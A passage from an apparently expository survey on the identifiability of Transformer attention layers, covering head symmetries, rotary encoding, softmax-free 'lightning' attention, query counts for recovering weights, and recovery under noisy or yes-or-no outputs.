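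Fewer queries are needed here because each returns a vector instead of a single number, not because of low rank. With scalar outputs, d² + d queries returned d² + d numbers, one for each unknown. Here the queries return 2d² + d numbers for 2d² unknowns. The d extra numbers are the output at the zero token, which is only the average of known vectors.

This shortcut assumes that every token can attend to every other. Language models usually stop tokens from attending to later ones, so the last input would reveal only the entries of W for which eᵢ comes no later than e_j. A second input with the unit vectors in reverse order would supply the rest, making d + 2 inputs in all.

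The full-rank condition matters more because U has rank r in an ordinary head. The outputs vary in only r dimensions, so one token's output can determine the weights of at most r + 1 tokens.

For layers with several heads, Sarangi and colleagues instead ask whether one finite list of inputs, chosen in advance, can distinguish all layers of a given size. Their general result is that almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough, where q is the identifiable dimension. A pair of layers has 2q free parameters. Requiring the two layers to agree on a generic input removes at least one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions, so no such pairs are left after 2q + 1 inputs. The argument applies to any function that a power series describes locally, including softmax attention.

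Rank affects 2q + 1 through q. Sarangi and colleagues let the query-key dimension k differ from the value dimension r, which gives a count of H(k(2d − k) + r(2d − r)) for one layer. When k = r, this equals the 2Hr(2d − r) counted above. The factor of two in 2q + 1 arises for the same reason that recovering every low-rank matrix takes a longer list than recovering one fixed matrix.

The general bound counts an answer of Nd numbers as a single equation. Two further results improve on this bound by using the structure of softmax. The table gives the counts for one layer of the original Transformer, with width 512 and eight heads of dimension 64.

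| Choice of inputs | Layers identified | Formula | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic three-token inputs | Every layer | 2q + 1 | 1,966,081 |
| Inputs of three different lengths | Almost every layer | d(2H + 1) + 1 | 8,705 |
| Repeated tokens in varying proportions | Every layer | 4dH + 1 | 16,385 |

The three-token inputs in the first row are enough for all lengths because Kim and Kim's three-token result also holds for full outputs. The second row uses inputs of one, three and 65 tokens. The third row resembles Kim and Kim's algorithm, which used copies of a token to separate the heads, but the theorem doesn't specify the required input length.

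The formulas in the last two rows don't contain the rank. But if H = d/r, as in the original Transformer, halving r doubles the number of heads and nearly doubles the number of inputs. The number of inputs also understates how much the observer has to read, because the 8,705 answers contain about 127 million numbers, more than a hundred times the number of unknowns.

The count d(2H + 1) + 1 also applies to a stack of attention layers of any depth, if the observer sees every layer's output and H is the largest number of heads in any layer. The observer then knows each layer's input, so they can identify the layers one at a time. An observer who sees only the final output has to rely on the 2q + 1 bound, where q grows with depth.

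Most of these results don't include an algorithm guaranteed to find the weights. For a stack with several heads, Sarangi and colleagues' procedure is to search for weights that reproduce every recorded output exactly. The theorem guarantees that, for almost every target, any such weights compute the right function. It doesn't guarantee that a solver will find them, and it gives no error bound for weights that fit only approximately. Kim and Kim's algorithm needs 8,388,593 scalar queries for a layer of the same size, but it does compute the weights, given exact arithmetic.

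Sarangi and colleagues fitted the weights with fewer inputs than the theorems require. They trained a copy of a random two-layer network of width 4, with two heads of dimension 2 in each layer. The copy became essentially exact with nine inputs when they used the outputs of both layers (the theorem requires 21), and with about 31 when they used only the final output (the theorem requires 193). Because the network is so small, the result is weak evidence that the same fit would succeed at width 512.

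The layers in these theorems have no feed-forward part, and the general bound would not hold if one with ReLU units were added. For any finite list of inputs, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks that agree on the whole list, using narrow bumps like the one that made binary search fail earlier. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid don't cause this problem.

### Sinusoidal encoding changes nothing

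The theorems above are for layers without position information. The original Transformer encodes position by adding a fixed vector p_n to the token at position n. The coordinates of p_n are sines and cosines of n at different frequencies.

The layer with sinusoidal encoding computes F(x₁ + p₁, ..., x_N + p_N), where F is the layer without it and p_i is the encoding of position i. Every sequence of vectors can be written as x₁ + p₁, ..., x_N + p_N for exactly one choice of x₁, ..., x_N. Two layers therefore compute the same function with the encoding exactly when they do without it. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* accordingly concludes that the layer has the same symmetries with and without the encoding.

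A learner who may submit any real vectors can cancel the encoding by submitting xₙ − pₙ in place of xₙ. All the earlier query algorithms then work with the same number of queries. This also holds for position vectors learned during training, as long as the learner knows them.

### Rotary encoding removes most of the query-key freedom

Many recent language models use rotary position encoding instead, which acts inside the attention head. It divides the r coordinates of the query and key vectors into r/2 pairs, so r must be even. At position n it rotates pair j by the angle nφ_j, with a different speed φ_j for each pair. Let R_n be the matrix that performs all these rotations. The score of token i, seen from token n, becomes

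(RᵢKxᵢ)ᵀ(R_nQx_n) = xᵢᵀKᵀR_{n−i}Qx_n,

because the two rotations partly cancel and leave only their difference. The score now depends on the distance t = n − i, and instead of one score matrix W the head has a family

W_t = KᵀR_tQ.

The rotation stands between K and Q and obstructs the cancellation that made them ambiguous. If we replace Q by AQ and K by A⁻ᵀK, the new score matrix at distance t is

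(A⁻ᵀK)ᵀR_t(AQ) = KᵀA⁻¹R_tAQ.

If A commutes with the rotation (R_tA = AR_t), then A⁻¹R_tA = A⁻¹AR_t = R_t, and the score matrix is unchanged. Otherwise the change generally affects the outputs.

To see which matrices commute with every R_t, we can treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number. R_t multiplies that number by a complex number of length one. Multiplying it by any nonzero complex number commutes with this rotation, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The real matrix for such a multiplication is a 2 × 2 block [a −b; b a], which rotates the pair and scales its length. A matrix that mixes different pairs does not commute, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. A therefore consists of r/2 separate blocks of this form, each with two free numbers.

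*Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that no other query-key symmetry remains. The value-output pair keeps its full freedom, since the rotation doesn't touch it, and the heads can still change places. A short calculation shows why other query-key changes fail. Suppose two heads with projections of rank r have the same score matrices at distances 1 and 2. Equality at distance 1 means that the second head's projections must be CQ and DK for some invertible C and D. The two equalities then become

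DᵀR₁C = R₁ and DᵀR₂C = R₂.

Multiplying the inverse of the first equation by the second gives C⁻¹R₁C = R₁, so C commutes with the rotation. The first equation then gives D = C⁻ᵀ.

In the opening example, Q = [1 2; 0 1] and K = [1 0; 3 1], and the matrix A = [2 1; 1 1] disguised them completely. If the head also rotates its single pair of coordinates by a quarter turn per position, so that R₁ = [0 −1; 1 0], the original head has W₁ = [3 5; 1 2] and the disguised head has W₁ = [12 31; 5 13]. With value vector (3, 1), the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a scalar output of 2.96 for the original head and 3.00 for the disguised one. By contrast, A = [1 −1; 1 1] commutes with the quarter turn, so it changes the projections to [1 1; 1 3] and [−1 −0.5; 2 0.5] but leaves W₁ unchanged.

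The theorem again requires all projections to have rank r. Two heads count as distinct if their score matrices differ at any distance, so heads with the same product KᵀQ no longer have to be merged. The original and disguised heads in the example share that product but are distinct at distance 1. The theorem also requires each head's score matrix to be non-zero at every distance. At distance zero, only the symmetric part of KᵀQ counts, because W₀ is used only when a token attends to itself. For instance, [0 1; −1 0] counts as zero there because it gives every token a score of zero with itself.

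### Counting what becomes identifiable

By the theorem, a head's query-key freedom falls from r² real dimensions to r, so the identifiable dimension of Q and K rises from 2rd − r² to 2rd − r.

| Width d | Head dimension r | Without rotation: 2rd − r² | With rotation: 2rd − r | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 61,440 | 65,472 | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 128 | 1,032,192 | 1,048,448 | 1.6% |

The number of unknowns is still of order rd, so rotary encoding doesn't remove the advantage of low rank. The function does determine more of Q and K than it would without rotation, when Q is determined only up to an arbitrary mixing of its r rows. With rotation, the learner can separate the rows into their pairs, and only a length and an angle for each pair remain unknown. At width 4,096 and head dimension 128, that leaves 128 undetermined numbers out of more than a million.

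*Functional Equivalence in Attention* argues that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions than ordinary attention, and offers this as a reason for its popularity. The rotary class has more dimensions, but it doesn't contain ordinary attention. An ordinary head uses the same score matrix at every distance, and a rotary head can't reproduce this unless the matrix is zero, because it rotates every pair of coordinates by an angle that changes with distance. Having more functions available also doesn't show that a model will learn better ones.

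The paper's experiments give some evidence that these symmetries matter in trained networks. The models were six-layer image and text classifiers whose first attention layer was reset and retrained from different starting points. Averaging the weights of two such models raised the loss, partly because equivalent heads can have different weights. Reordering the heads alone left roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the increase. Also aligning the query-key and value-output pairs left between 7 and 12 per cent, with or without rotary encoding. The query-key alignment is a much smaller problem for rotary heads, because each pair of coordinates has only one block to fit.

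On large datasets, however, the same alignment did not remove the increase between models that had been reset and retrained in full. The symmetries of a single layer may not explain all the differences between whole networks.

### Recovering a rotary head from queries

Aligning two sets of known weights is easier than finding weights from outputs. Neither *Functional Equivalence in Attention* nor Sarangi and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers rotary attention from queries, and the algorithms of Bhattamishra and colleagues and of Kim and Kim are for heads without position encoding. Sarangi and colleagues' general bound still applies to a rotary layer at a fixed input length, because rotations preserve the smoothness the bound requires.

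For one rotary head, however, we can adapt the earlier methods. The derivation below is not a theorem from these papers. It assumes the weaker access of the earlier sections, with one exact number at the last token. One-token queries still return v, which must not be zero. On the tokens a and b, the head returns

y = bᵀv + σ(aᵀW₁b − bᵀW₀b) × (a − b)ᵀv.

Setting a = 0 gives bᵀW₀b, and other choices of a then give aᵀW₁b. To measure W₂, the learner submits a, the zero vector and b. Their attention weights are proportional to exp(aᵀW₂b), 1 and exp(bᵀW₀b), and only the first is unknown. As before, random vectors avoid the special cases in which the output contains no information about the score.

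The column-and-row scheme then recovers W₁ from r(2d − r) measurements. W₂ needs only r² more, because its rows and columns span the same spaces as those of W₁. With the matrices Ψ and Ω from that scheme, the learner computes

N = (ΨW₁Ω)⁻¹(ΨW₂Ω) = C⁻¹R₁C, where C = QΩ.

The eigenvectors of N determine C up to a matrix that commutes with the rotation. Since (ΨW₁Ω)⁻¹ΨW₁ equals C⁻¹Q, multiplying C by it gives Q, and K then follows from W₁. In the quarter-turn example, with Ψ and Ω equal to the identity, N is [−2 −5; 1 2]. One possible result is Q′ = [1 0; 2 5], which is the true Q multiplied by the commuting matrix [1 −2; 2 1].

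The learner uses 2rd queries for W₁ and W₂, d for the numbers bᵀW₀b, and d for v. At width 4,096 and head dimension 128, the total is 1,056,768 queries for 1,052,544 identifiable numbers.

Several rotary heads are harder to separate. Kim and Kim's interpolation needs all the copies of b to have the same score, but rotary encoding gives copies at different distances different scores. Zero tokens could replace the copies, since a zero token has score zero at every distance. With m zero tokens placed before a and b, the output is again a sum of fractions, one per head, with denominators m + ρ_h. But ρ_h is now the sum exp(aᵀW₁b) + exp(bᵀW₀b) for head h. The sum for a + a′ isn't generally the product of the sums for a and a′, so matching the heads across queries would need a new method.

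## Stacked attention layers without softmax

The recovery algorithms so far work on a single attention layer. A stack of layers is harder, because an observer who sees only the final output doesn't know what entered the second layer. If we remove softmax, every output becomes a polynomial in the input coordinates, and algebraic geometry has tools for deciding when two sets of parameters give the same polynomial. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) uses these tools to find which parameters of a stack of any depth can be determined from its outputs. Each layer has one head and no feed-forward part or position encoding, and the observer sees the full output vector at every token.

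### One layer as a cubic polynomial

Lightning attention uses the raw scores as weights. The output at token n is

y_n = (x₁ᵀWx_n)Ux₁ + ... + (x_NᵀWx_n)Ux_N = UGWx_n, where G = x₁x₁ᵀ + ... + x_Nx_Nᵀ.

As before, W = KᵀQ has rank at most r. U is a d × d value matrix, and Henry and colleagues don't restrict its rank. The layer computes G once for all tokens, so the work grows linearly in N instead of quadratically, which explains the name. Each output coordinate is a sum of products of three input coordinates, so it is a cubic polynomial. Two layers give degree 9, and l layers give degree 3ˡ.

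The function space of an architecture, or neuromanifold, is the set of all functions it can compute as its weights vary. Earlier sections called the dimension of this space the identifiable dimension. A function's fibre is the set of all weight settings that produce that function. For almost all weights, the fibres have the same dimension, and the dimension of the function space is the number of weights minus this fibre dimension.

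The fibre of a lightning layer contains the usual invertible changes of Q and K, which leave W unchanged. It also contains a scaling that softmax attention lacks. Replacing W by λW and U by U/λ, for any non-zero λ, does not change UGWx_n.

The head used earlier has W = [0.5 −1; 0 2] and value vector v = (1, 2). For the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1), the scores are 4 and 2, and v also maps the tokens to 4 and 2, so the output without softmax is 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20. Doubling W and halving v gives 8 × 2 + 4 × 1, which is also 20. With softmax, the same change moves the output from 3.76 to 1.98. Softmax weights add up to one, so if all the tokens equal x, the layer returns Ux whatever the scores are. This fixes the size of U, because no change to W can offset a change in U on such inputs.

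Henry and colleagues prove that, for two or more tokens, scaling is usually the only ambiguity in the pair (W, U). One exception is a layer that always outputs zero, which happens when either matrix is zero. The other is a layer where both matrices have rank one. If W = kqᵀ and U = hvᵀ, the output at token n is

(qᵀx_n) × [(kᵀx₁)(vᵀx₁) + ... + (kᵀx_N)(vᵀx_N)] × h,

and exchanging k and v makes no difference. The layer doesn't reveal which of these two vectors belongs to the scores and which to the values.

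Apart from these exceptions, the fibre in terms of W and U is one-dimensional. For r ≤ d, the function space therefore has dimension r(2d − r) + d² − 1, or r(2d − r) + d − 1 if the output is a single number. Each dimension is one less than for softmax attention.

### The function space at width two

When d = r = 2 and the output is a number, W and v have six entries and the function space has dimension five. We can write this space down explicitly. Suppose the input consists of a token a and a last token b. Subtracting the output for b alone leaves

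f(a, b) − f(b) = (aᵀWb)(aᵀv) = b₁q₁(a) + b₂q₂(a),

where q₁(a) = (aᵀw₁)(aᵀv), q₂(a) = (aᵀw₂)(aᵀv), and w₁ and w₂ are the columns of W. In the example, with a = (s, t),

q₁ = 0.5s² + st and q₂ = −s² + 4t².

The six coefficients of q₁ and q₂ determine the function, but they can't take arbitrary values, because both polynomials must contain the factor aᵀv, here s + 2t. If the coefficients are α, β, γ for q₁ and α′, β′, γ′ for q₂, a common factor requires

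(αγ′ − α′γ)² = (αβ′ − α′β)(βγ′ − β′γ).

In the example, both sides of the equation equal 4. Changing the last coefficient from 4 to 5 makes them 6.25 and 5, so no lightning head of this size produces the same q₁ with q₂ = −s² + 5t². One equation among six coefficients leaves five dimensions, as the formula requires. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (2025) works through this case and notes that cubic functions of two such tokens, with one output per token, form a 40-dimensional space, of which attention spans only six dimensions. A few pairs satisfy the equation even though no such head produces them, such as q₁ = q₂ = s² + t², whose common factors are not real.

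*Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) shows how the rank bound affects these equations for larger widths. The d quadratic polynomials share the factor aᵀv, and their remaining factors aᵀw₁, ..., aᵀw_d span at most r dimensions. Coefficients that violate any of the resulting equations can't come from such a head.

### Recovering one head without softmax

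The same subtraction leads to a query algorithm for one scalar head. This short derivation is not one of Henry and colleagues' results. For a fixed b, the product (aᵀWb)(aᵀv) is zero when aᵀWb = 0 or aᵀv = 0. Only the first condition depends on b, so the learner can find v by comparing where the product is zero for two choices of b.

In the example, let a = (t, 1). For b = (0, 1) the product is (2 − t)(t + 2), and for b = (1, 0) it is 0.5t(t + 2). Each is a quadratic in t, so three values determine it. Both are zero at t = −2, so v is perpendicular to (−2, 1) and therefore a multiple of (1, 2). In width d, the learner repeats this along d − 1 lines through one point, which takes about 4d queries.

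Once the learner chooses a scale for v, dividing by aᵀv gives aᵀWb, the same rank-one measurement that softmax attention provided. The learner can then use the column-and-row scheme to find W from r(2d − r) measurements, plus d queries for the values f(b). Low rank reduces the number of queries by as much as it did with softmax.

### Passing changes from layer to layer

Let layer i have score matrix W_i and value matrix U_i. The second layer receives tokens of the form U₁z, so its scores are

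(U₁z)ᵀW₂(U₁z′) = zᵀ(U₁ᵀW₂U₁)z′.

We can therefore leave out U₁ in the first layer, use U₁ᵀW₂U₁ as the score matrix of the second, and apply U₁ at the end. Repeating this moves all the value matrices to the end of the network. The function depends only on their product and on one effective score matrix per layer:

L = U_l ... U₁, M₁ = W₁ and M_i = (U_{i−1} ... U₁)ᵀW_i(U_{i−1} ... U₁).

This reduction works with or without softmax, and it exposes a large symmetry between layers. Multiply the output of layer i by an invertible d × d matrix C, and undo the change in the next layer:

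U_i → CU_i, U_{i+1} → U_{i+1}C⁻¹, W_{i+1} → C⁻ᵀW_{i+1}C⁻¹.

L and all the M_i stay the same. C can be chosen separately at each of the l − 1 boundaries between layers, so this symmetry accounts for (l − 1)d² dimensions of the fibre.

Without softmax, rescaling one layer can also be cancelled in another. Doubling M₁ doubles the first layer's output and, because the second layer is cubic in its input, multiplies the output of a two-layer network by eight. Dividing either M₂ or L by eight cancels this. An l-layer network has l independent scalings of this kind.

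Henry and colleagues prove that for almost all weights there are no other symmetries. Their theorem requires at least three tokens, a non-zero L, effective score matrices of rank at least two, and no skew-symmetric M_i after the first layer (M is skew-symmetric if Mᵀ = −M).

A two-layer calculation shows how the polynomial keeps the layers apart. Take two tokens a and b, look at the output for b, and keep only the terms in which b appears once. The first layer, without its value matrix, turns a into (aᵀM₁a)a and b into (aᵀM₁b)a. The second layer then gives

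(aᵀM₂a)(aᵀM₁a)²(aᵀM₁b) × La.

The second layer's quadratic polynomial appears once and the first layer's appears squared, so factoring the expression shows which polynomial belongs to which layer. In deeper networks the exponents involve different powers of three. Factoring determines only the symmetric part of M₂, since a skew-symmetric matrix contributes nothing to aᵀM₂a. The proof uses terms with a third token to determine the skew-symmetric part.

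### Counting the dimension of a stack

If every layer has width d and head dimension r ≤ d, with r and d at least two, the dimension of the function space is

l × r(2d − r) + d² − l.

Each layer's rank-r score matrix contributes r(2d − r) independent numbers. The value matrices together contribute d², because only their product matters. The scalings reduce the total by l.

With two layers of width 4 and head dimension 2, each layer has 16 weights in Q and K together and 16 in U, for a total of 64. The invertible changes of Q and K remove 2 × 2² = 8 degrees of freedom, the changes between layers remove 4² = 16, and the scalings remove 2. This leaves a function space of dimension 38, so more than a third of the weights are redundant.

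The next table applies the formula to stacks of six layers of width 512. In the last row, the value matrices also have rank at most 64, as in an ordinary attention head. We can treat such a network as one with hidden layers of width r, which Henry and colleagues' general formula covers. The network's dimension is 2r(2d − r) + (l − 1)r² − l.

| Six layers, d = 512 | Weights | Dimension without softmax |
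|---|---|---|
| r = 512, U unrestricted | 4,718,592 | 1,835,002 |
| r = 64, U unrestricted | 1,966,080 | 630,778 |
| r = 64, U also of rank at most 64 | 786,432 | 143,354 |

Low rank has a much larger effect in the last row because every layer after the first receives tokens confined to 64 dimensions. The effective score matrix in each of those layers then has only 64² = 4,096 independent numbers instead of 61,440.

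When r = d, a deep stack has nearly three times as many weights as dimensions. Henry and colleagues give a ratio of 3/2 because they start from 1.5d²l weights, but their own definition of the network gives 3d²l.

### The conjecture for softmax

With softmax, the symmetries inside W and between layers remain, but the scalings disappear. Henry and colleagues conjecture that no other symmetries remain, so almost every deep softmax network determines L and M₁, ..., M_l uniquely. Their conjecture covers any normaliser that, like the exponential, is positive and never takes the same value twice. The dimension would then be l × r(2d − r) + d², or 40 instead of 38 for the small network.

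The proof covers one layer and uses three kinds of input. An input of identical tokens reveals U, one token x among zero vectors reveals xᵀWx, and one token among copies of a second token reveals the rest of W.

For deeper networks, they ran a numerical check on two-layer softmax networks with head dimension 2 and widths from 3 to 10, evaluating each on 250 random inputs of three tokens. They counted how many independent ways the outputs could change when the weights changed slightly, and the count matched the formula at every width. The count measures only the dimension of a fibre, however. It would be the same if a second, quite different set of parameters gave the same function, so the check supports the dimension formula more directly than it supports uniqueness.

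The deep case was still open when *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* appeared in January 2026. That October, Konda (2026) reported a proof in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. It covers every normaliser that can be written locally as a power series, including softmax. The preprint is too recent to have had much outside scrutiny. The theorem requires L ≠ 0 and effective score matrices that are not skew-symmetric, though for softmax the last score matrix may be arbitrary.

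The result also shows why the numerical check was not conclusive. For a normaliser such as exp(s²), which ignores the sign of the score s, M_i and −M_i give the same function, so each M_i is determined only up to sign. The dimension is still the same. Henry and colleagues' conjecture excludes these normalisers.

### How the layers separate under softmax

Konda recovers the layers in order, using tokens that are nearly equal. If all tokens equal m, every layer returns m and the network outputs Lm, which reveals L. Now take two tokens, m + εz and m − εz, with small ε. One softmax layer with score matrix M moves their mean by about ε²(mᵀMz)z and leaves them about ±ε³(zᵀMz)z from the new mean. The second layer therefore receives tokens with a spread of order ε³ and moves their mean by order ε⁶. The third moves it by order ε¹⁸. An observer can find M₁ from the lowest-order term, calculate the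 first layer's exact effect, subtract it, and find M₂ from the lowest-order term that remains.

For example, suppose every layer has width one and M = 1, and the input tokens are 1.1 and 0.9. The first layer returns about 1.01096 and 1.00898, which moves the mean by 0.01 but shrinks the gap between the tokens from 0.2 to 0.002. The second layer moves the mean by about 10⁻⁶ and the third by about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small a change to be represented in a 64-bit number close to 1. More widely spaced tokens would help, but the proof relies on the limit of small ε.

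Small weights also make deep layers hard to detect. Konda studied a three-layer network of width 4 and head dimension 2, with 96 weights and a predicted dimension of 52. When the query and key weights are small, halving all of them roughly halves the output's sensitivity to the first layer's query and key weights, but reduces its sensitivity to the third layer's by a factor of about 131,000. Calculations with 120 digits gave all 52 dimensions. Standard 64-bit arithmetic, with a usual cutoff for negligible values, gave only 40, leaving out the 12 that belong to the third layer.

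In some networks, no query can reveal the later layers' score matrices. If M₁ = 0 in a softmax network, for example, the first layer replaces every token with the mean of all the tokens. Later layers leave identical tokens unchanged, so their score matrices have no effect on the output. Konda classifies all such exceptions for two-layer softmax networks, but some deeper combinations remain open, as do normalisers without a power series.

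### What the dimension says about examples and queries

Dimension gives a lower limit on the number of queries. By the continuity argument used earlier, identifying the function of the small network with dimension 38 from a fixed list of inputs requires at least 38 output numbers. A three-token query returns 12 numbers, so three queries return only 36, which is too few. By Sarangi and colleagues' bound of 2q + 1, 77 random inputs are enough to distinguish any two networks of this size that compute different functions. *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* establishes the same count for a different class of models.

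Henry and colleagues argue that the number of random examples needed for learning grows in proportion to the dimension of the function space, so an estimate based on the number of weights would be too high. The theorem they cite applies to yes-or-no classifiers and uses a different measure of size, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. They treat the dimension of the function space as the continuous counterpart of that measure and don't derive an error bound for attention.

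Neither count provides an algorithm, because the learner still has to solve a system of polynomial equations, which is hard in general. Treating every coefficient of the output polynomial as a separate unknown makes the equations linear, but a polynomial of degree 9 in 12 input coordinates can have 167,960 coefficients, and the learner would then have to factor the polynomial. Konda's proof isn't a practical method either. It uses derivatives of the network at the zero input up to order 7 for two softmax layers, 19 for three and 55 for four, and lower-order derivatives contain no information about the last score matrix. Konda also shows that finitely many ordinary inputs can replace these derivatives locally, but leaves open how to design those inputs efficiently.

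Treating the coefficients as separate unknowns works for a single layer. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) reduces one-layer attention without softmax, with any number of heads, to linear regression. From on the order of d⁴/ε random examples, its algorithm finds a layer whose expected squared error is within ε of the best possible. Each output coordinate at the last token has d²(d + 1)/2 coefficients. The paper also gives a way to check whether the examples vary enough to determine all of them. If they do, and some layer fits the data exactly, every best fit computes the same function on all inputs.

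This regression ignores low rank. At width 512 there are about 67 million coefficients per output coordinate, while a scalar head of dimension 64 has only 61,951 independent numbers. The algorithm also returns up to d² heads, which needn't resemble the original ones. Without softmax, heads can mix. The pairs (W₁, U₁) and (W₂, U₂) give the same sum as

(W₁, U₁ + U₂) and (W₂ − W₁, U₂).

Bounding the head dimension helps rule out this mixing. If W₁ and W₂ are typical matrices of rank r ≤ d/2, then W₂ − W₁ has rank 2r, so a head of dimension r can't produce it. Kim and Kim's theorem on distinct heads implies that softmax prevents this mixing at any rank.

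### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

Transformers used in practice have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. With this connection, a lightning layer returns x_n + UGWx_n. The next layer receives x_n as well as the contribution UGWx_n, so later layers can't undo an invertible change C made to the contribution alone. The value matrices therefore no longer merge into one product L, and they become more identifiable.

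Henry and colleagues expected residual connections to break the scaling symmetry too. These connections stop scale from passing between layers, but doubling W and halving U within a layer still leaves UGWx_n unchanged. For the two-layer network with 64 weights, the known symmetries then remove only 8 + 2 = 10 dimensions, so the dimension is at most 54 instead of 38. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) addresses the wider class of polynomial networks with residual connections.

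One symmetry across layers remains if the learner can't submit vectors directly. *ARO* (2026) describes it for Transformers with RMSNorm, which divides each token vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector doesn't change that size, so we can rotate the token vectors throughout the network if we also rotate every matrix that reads or writes them to match. Someone who submits only text would see no difference, but a learner who feeds vectors into the first layer and reads them from the last would notice the rotation.

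A feed-forward layer also keeps the value matrices from merging, because its non-linear units separate one attention layer from the next. Without residual connections, the invertible changes on either side of it remain possible, since its weight matrices can undo them. With ReLU units the network is no longer a polynomial, so Henry and colleagues' factoring argument doesn't apply. Results for feed-forward networks alone don't replace that argument. According to *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025), almost all deep ReLU networks are identifiable if no layer is wider than the one before it, but the original Transformer's feed-forward layers don't meet this condition.

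## Noisy, rounded and yes-or-no outputs

The recovery algorithms so far assume exact outputs, but computers round numbers, and a model's owner may add noise or return only yes or no. Small errors matter because the learner has to invert the sigmoid. An attention weight p corresponds to the score ln(p/(1 − p)), so a small error in p produces an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the score. This factor is 4 when the score is 0 and about 22,000 when the score is 10.

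For example, changing W₂₂ to 10 in the head with v = (1, 2) and W = [0.5 −1; 0 2] gives an output of 3.99991, to five decimal places, for the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1). A learner who sees only four decimal places calculates W₂₂ as 9.90. With three, the output is 4.000, so the attention weight appears to be 1 and the score infinite.

### Scaling the tokens

Bhattamishra and colleagues solve this problem for one head by making the scores small. In their noise model, each output may be wrong by up to τ. Repeating a query returns the same wrong answer, so the learner can't average the error away. They assume that the length of v is at most one, that its non-zero entries are at least μ in absolute value, and that the learner knows a bound B ≥ 2 on ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries.

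To find W_ij when v_i ≠ 0, the learner submits the tokens

x₁ = e_i/B + e_j/2 and x₂ = e_j/2.

The scores differ by W_ij/(2B), which lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The attention weight therefore lies between 0.378 and 0.622, and inverting the sigmoid in this range magnifies errors by a factor of less than 5. If noise pushes the estimated weight outside the range, the learner replaces it with the nearest endpoint.

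Two other steps magnify the error. The first token contributes only v_i/B more than the second, so the learner calculates the attention weight by dividing by a number that may be as small as μ/B. The learner knows v_i only approximately, which can double the magnification, so this step multiplies the error by at most 2B/μ. After inverting the sigmoid, the learner multiplies by 2B to get W_ij. The product of the three factors is 20B²/μ.

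For the whole matrix to have an error of at most ε_W, it is enough that each entry has an error of at most ε_W/d. After allowing for the errors in v, Bhattamishra and colleagues arrive at the tolerance

τ ≤ μ ε_W/(80B²d).

With d = 64, B = 10, μ = 0.01 and ε_W = 0.1, this is 0.001/512,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Rounding an output between 0.25 and 0.5 to 32 bits can change it by 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is too much. With 64-bit outputs, the same formula gives an error in W below 3 × 10⁻⁹. The number of queries is d² + d, as with exact outputs.

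If the entries of W keep the same typical size as heads get wider, B grows in proportion to d, so the tolerance falls as 1/d³. At width 4,096, with μ and ε_W unchanged, it would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

When v_i = 0, the learner uses e_i + e_p instead of e_i, where v_p ≠ 0, and subtracts its estimate of W_pj. Two errors now add up, so Bhattamishra and colleagues halve the tolerance. The score difference can also reach 0.71, which is outside the range their proof allows. Shrinking this probe by a factor of √2 fixes this and changes only the constant.

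### Longer tokens reduce the noise

The tolerance is sufficient for these particular tokens, but a learner who may submit any real vectors can do better. The following derivation is not one of Bhattamishra and colleagues' results. Choose a large number c and submit

x₁ = ce_i + e_j/(2Bc) and x₂ = e_j/(2Bc).

The score difference is still W_ij/(2B), but the first token's contribution now exceeds the second's by cv_i. The learner can also find v from the longer one-token inputs ce_i. The effect of a fixed error τ is then proportional to τ/c, so any τ is tolerable if c is large enough.

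The table shows the result for the head with W₂₂ = 10, using B = 12 and, in the last row, c = 100.

| Tokens | Exact output | W₂₂ from four decimals | W₂₂ from three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) and (0, 1) | 3.99991 | 9.90 | infinite |
| (0, 0.5833) and (0, 0.5) | 1.10045 | 9.97 | 9.73 |
| (0, 100.0004) and (0, 0.0004) | 120.53790 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Computers usually keep a fixed number of significant digits instead of decimal places, so the rounding error grows with the output. Longer tokens still help, because the relative error in the attention weight becomes about as small as the relative error in the output, however small v_i is. In the example with d = 64, 32-bit outputs and c = 1,000 would give an error in W below 0.001 if v has no zero entries. This assumes that the model does not rescale its inputs, but many Transformers do rescale them.

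### Recovering a head from yes-or-no answers

A membership query reveals only whether the output is positive, so the learner can't calculate an attention weight from one answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues instead vary the input until the answer changes. They assume v has length one and every entry is at least μ in absolute value, so v can no longer contain zeros.

Let s be 1/(2B) or −1/(2B), with the opposite sign to v_j/v_i. For each positive number t, the learner can submit the tokens

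x₁ = (s/t)e_i + te_j and x₂ = te_j.

The score difference is sW_ij for every t, so the attention weight stays fixed while the output varies:

tv_j + σ(sW_ij) × (s/t)v_i.

The two terms have opposite signs. The second dominates when t is small and the first when t is large, so the output changes sign exactly once, at

t² = σ(sW_ij) × |v_i/v_j|/(2B).

The learner finds this point by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the sign change. If the learner knows the ratio v_i/v_j, it can compute σ(sW_ij) from t, and then W_ij.

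The original head has v = (1, 2) and W₁₂ = −1, though only the ratio of the entries of v matters here. With B = 2.5, i = 1 and j = 2, s is −0.2 and the output is 2t − 0.10997/t. Suppose the learner knows that the output changes sign between t = 0.141 and t = 0.707. The answer is "yes" at t = 0.424 and t = 0.283 but "no" at t = 0.212, so the change lies between 0.212 and 0.283. Further halvings give t = 0.23448. Then σ(sW₁₂) = 10t² = 0.5498, so sW₁₂ = 0.2 and W₁₂ = −1.

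Before it can do this, the learner needs an accurate estimate of v. Bhattamishra and colleagues submit random one-token inputs x of length one and average the vectors x, with a minus sign wherever the answer is "no". The average points in the direction of v, but its random error falls only with the square root of the number of queries. Their bound on the total, with failure probability δ, is of order

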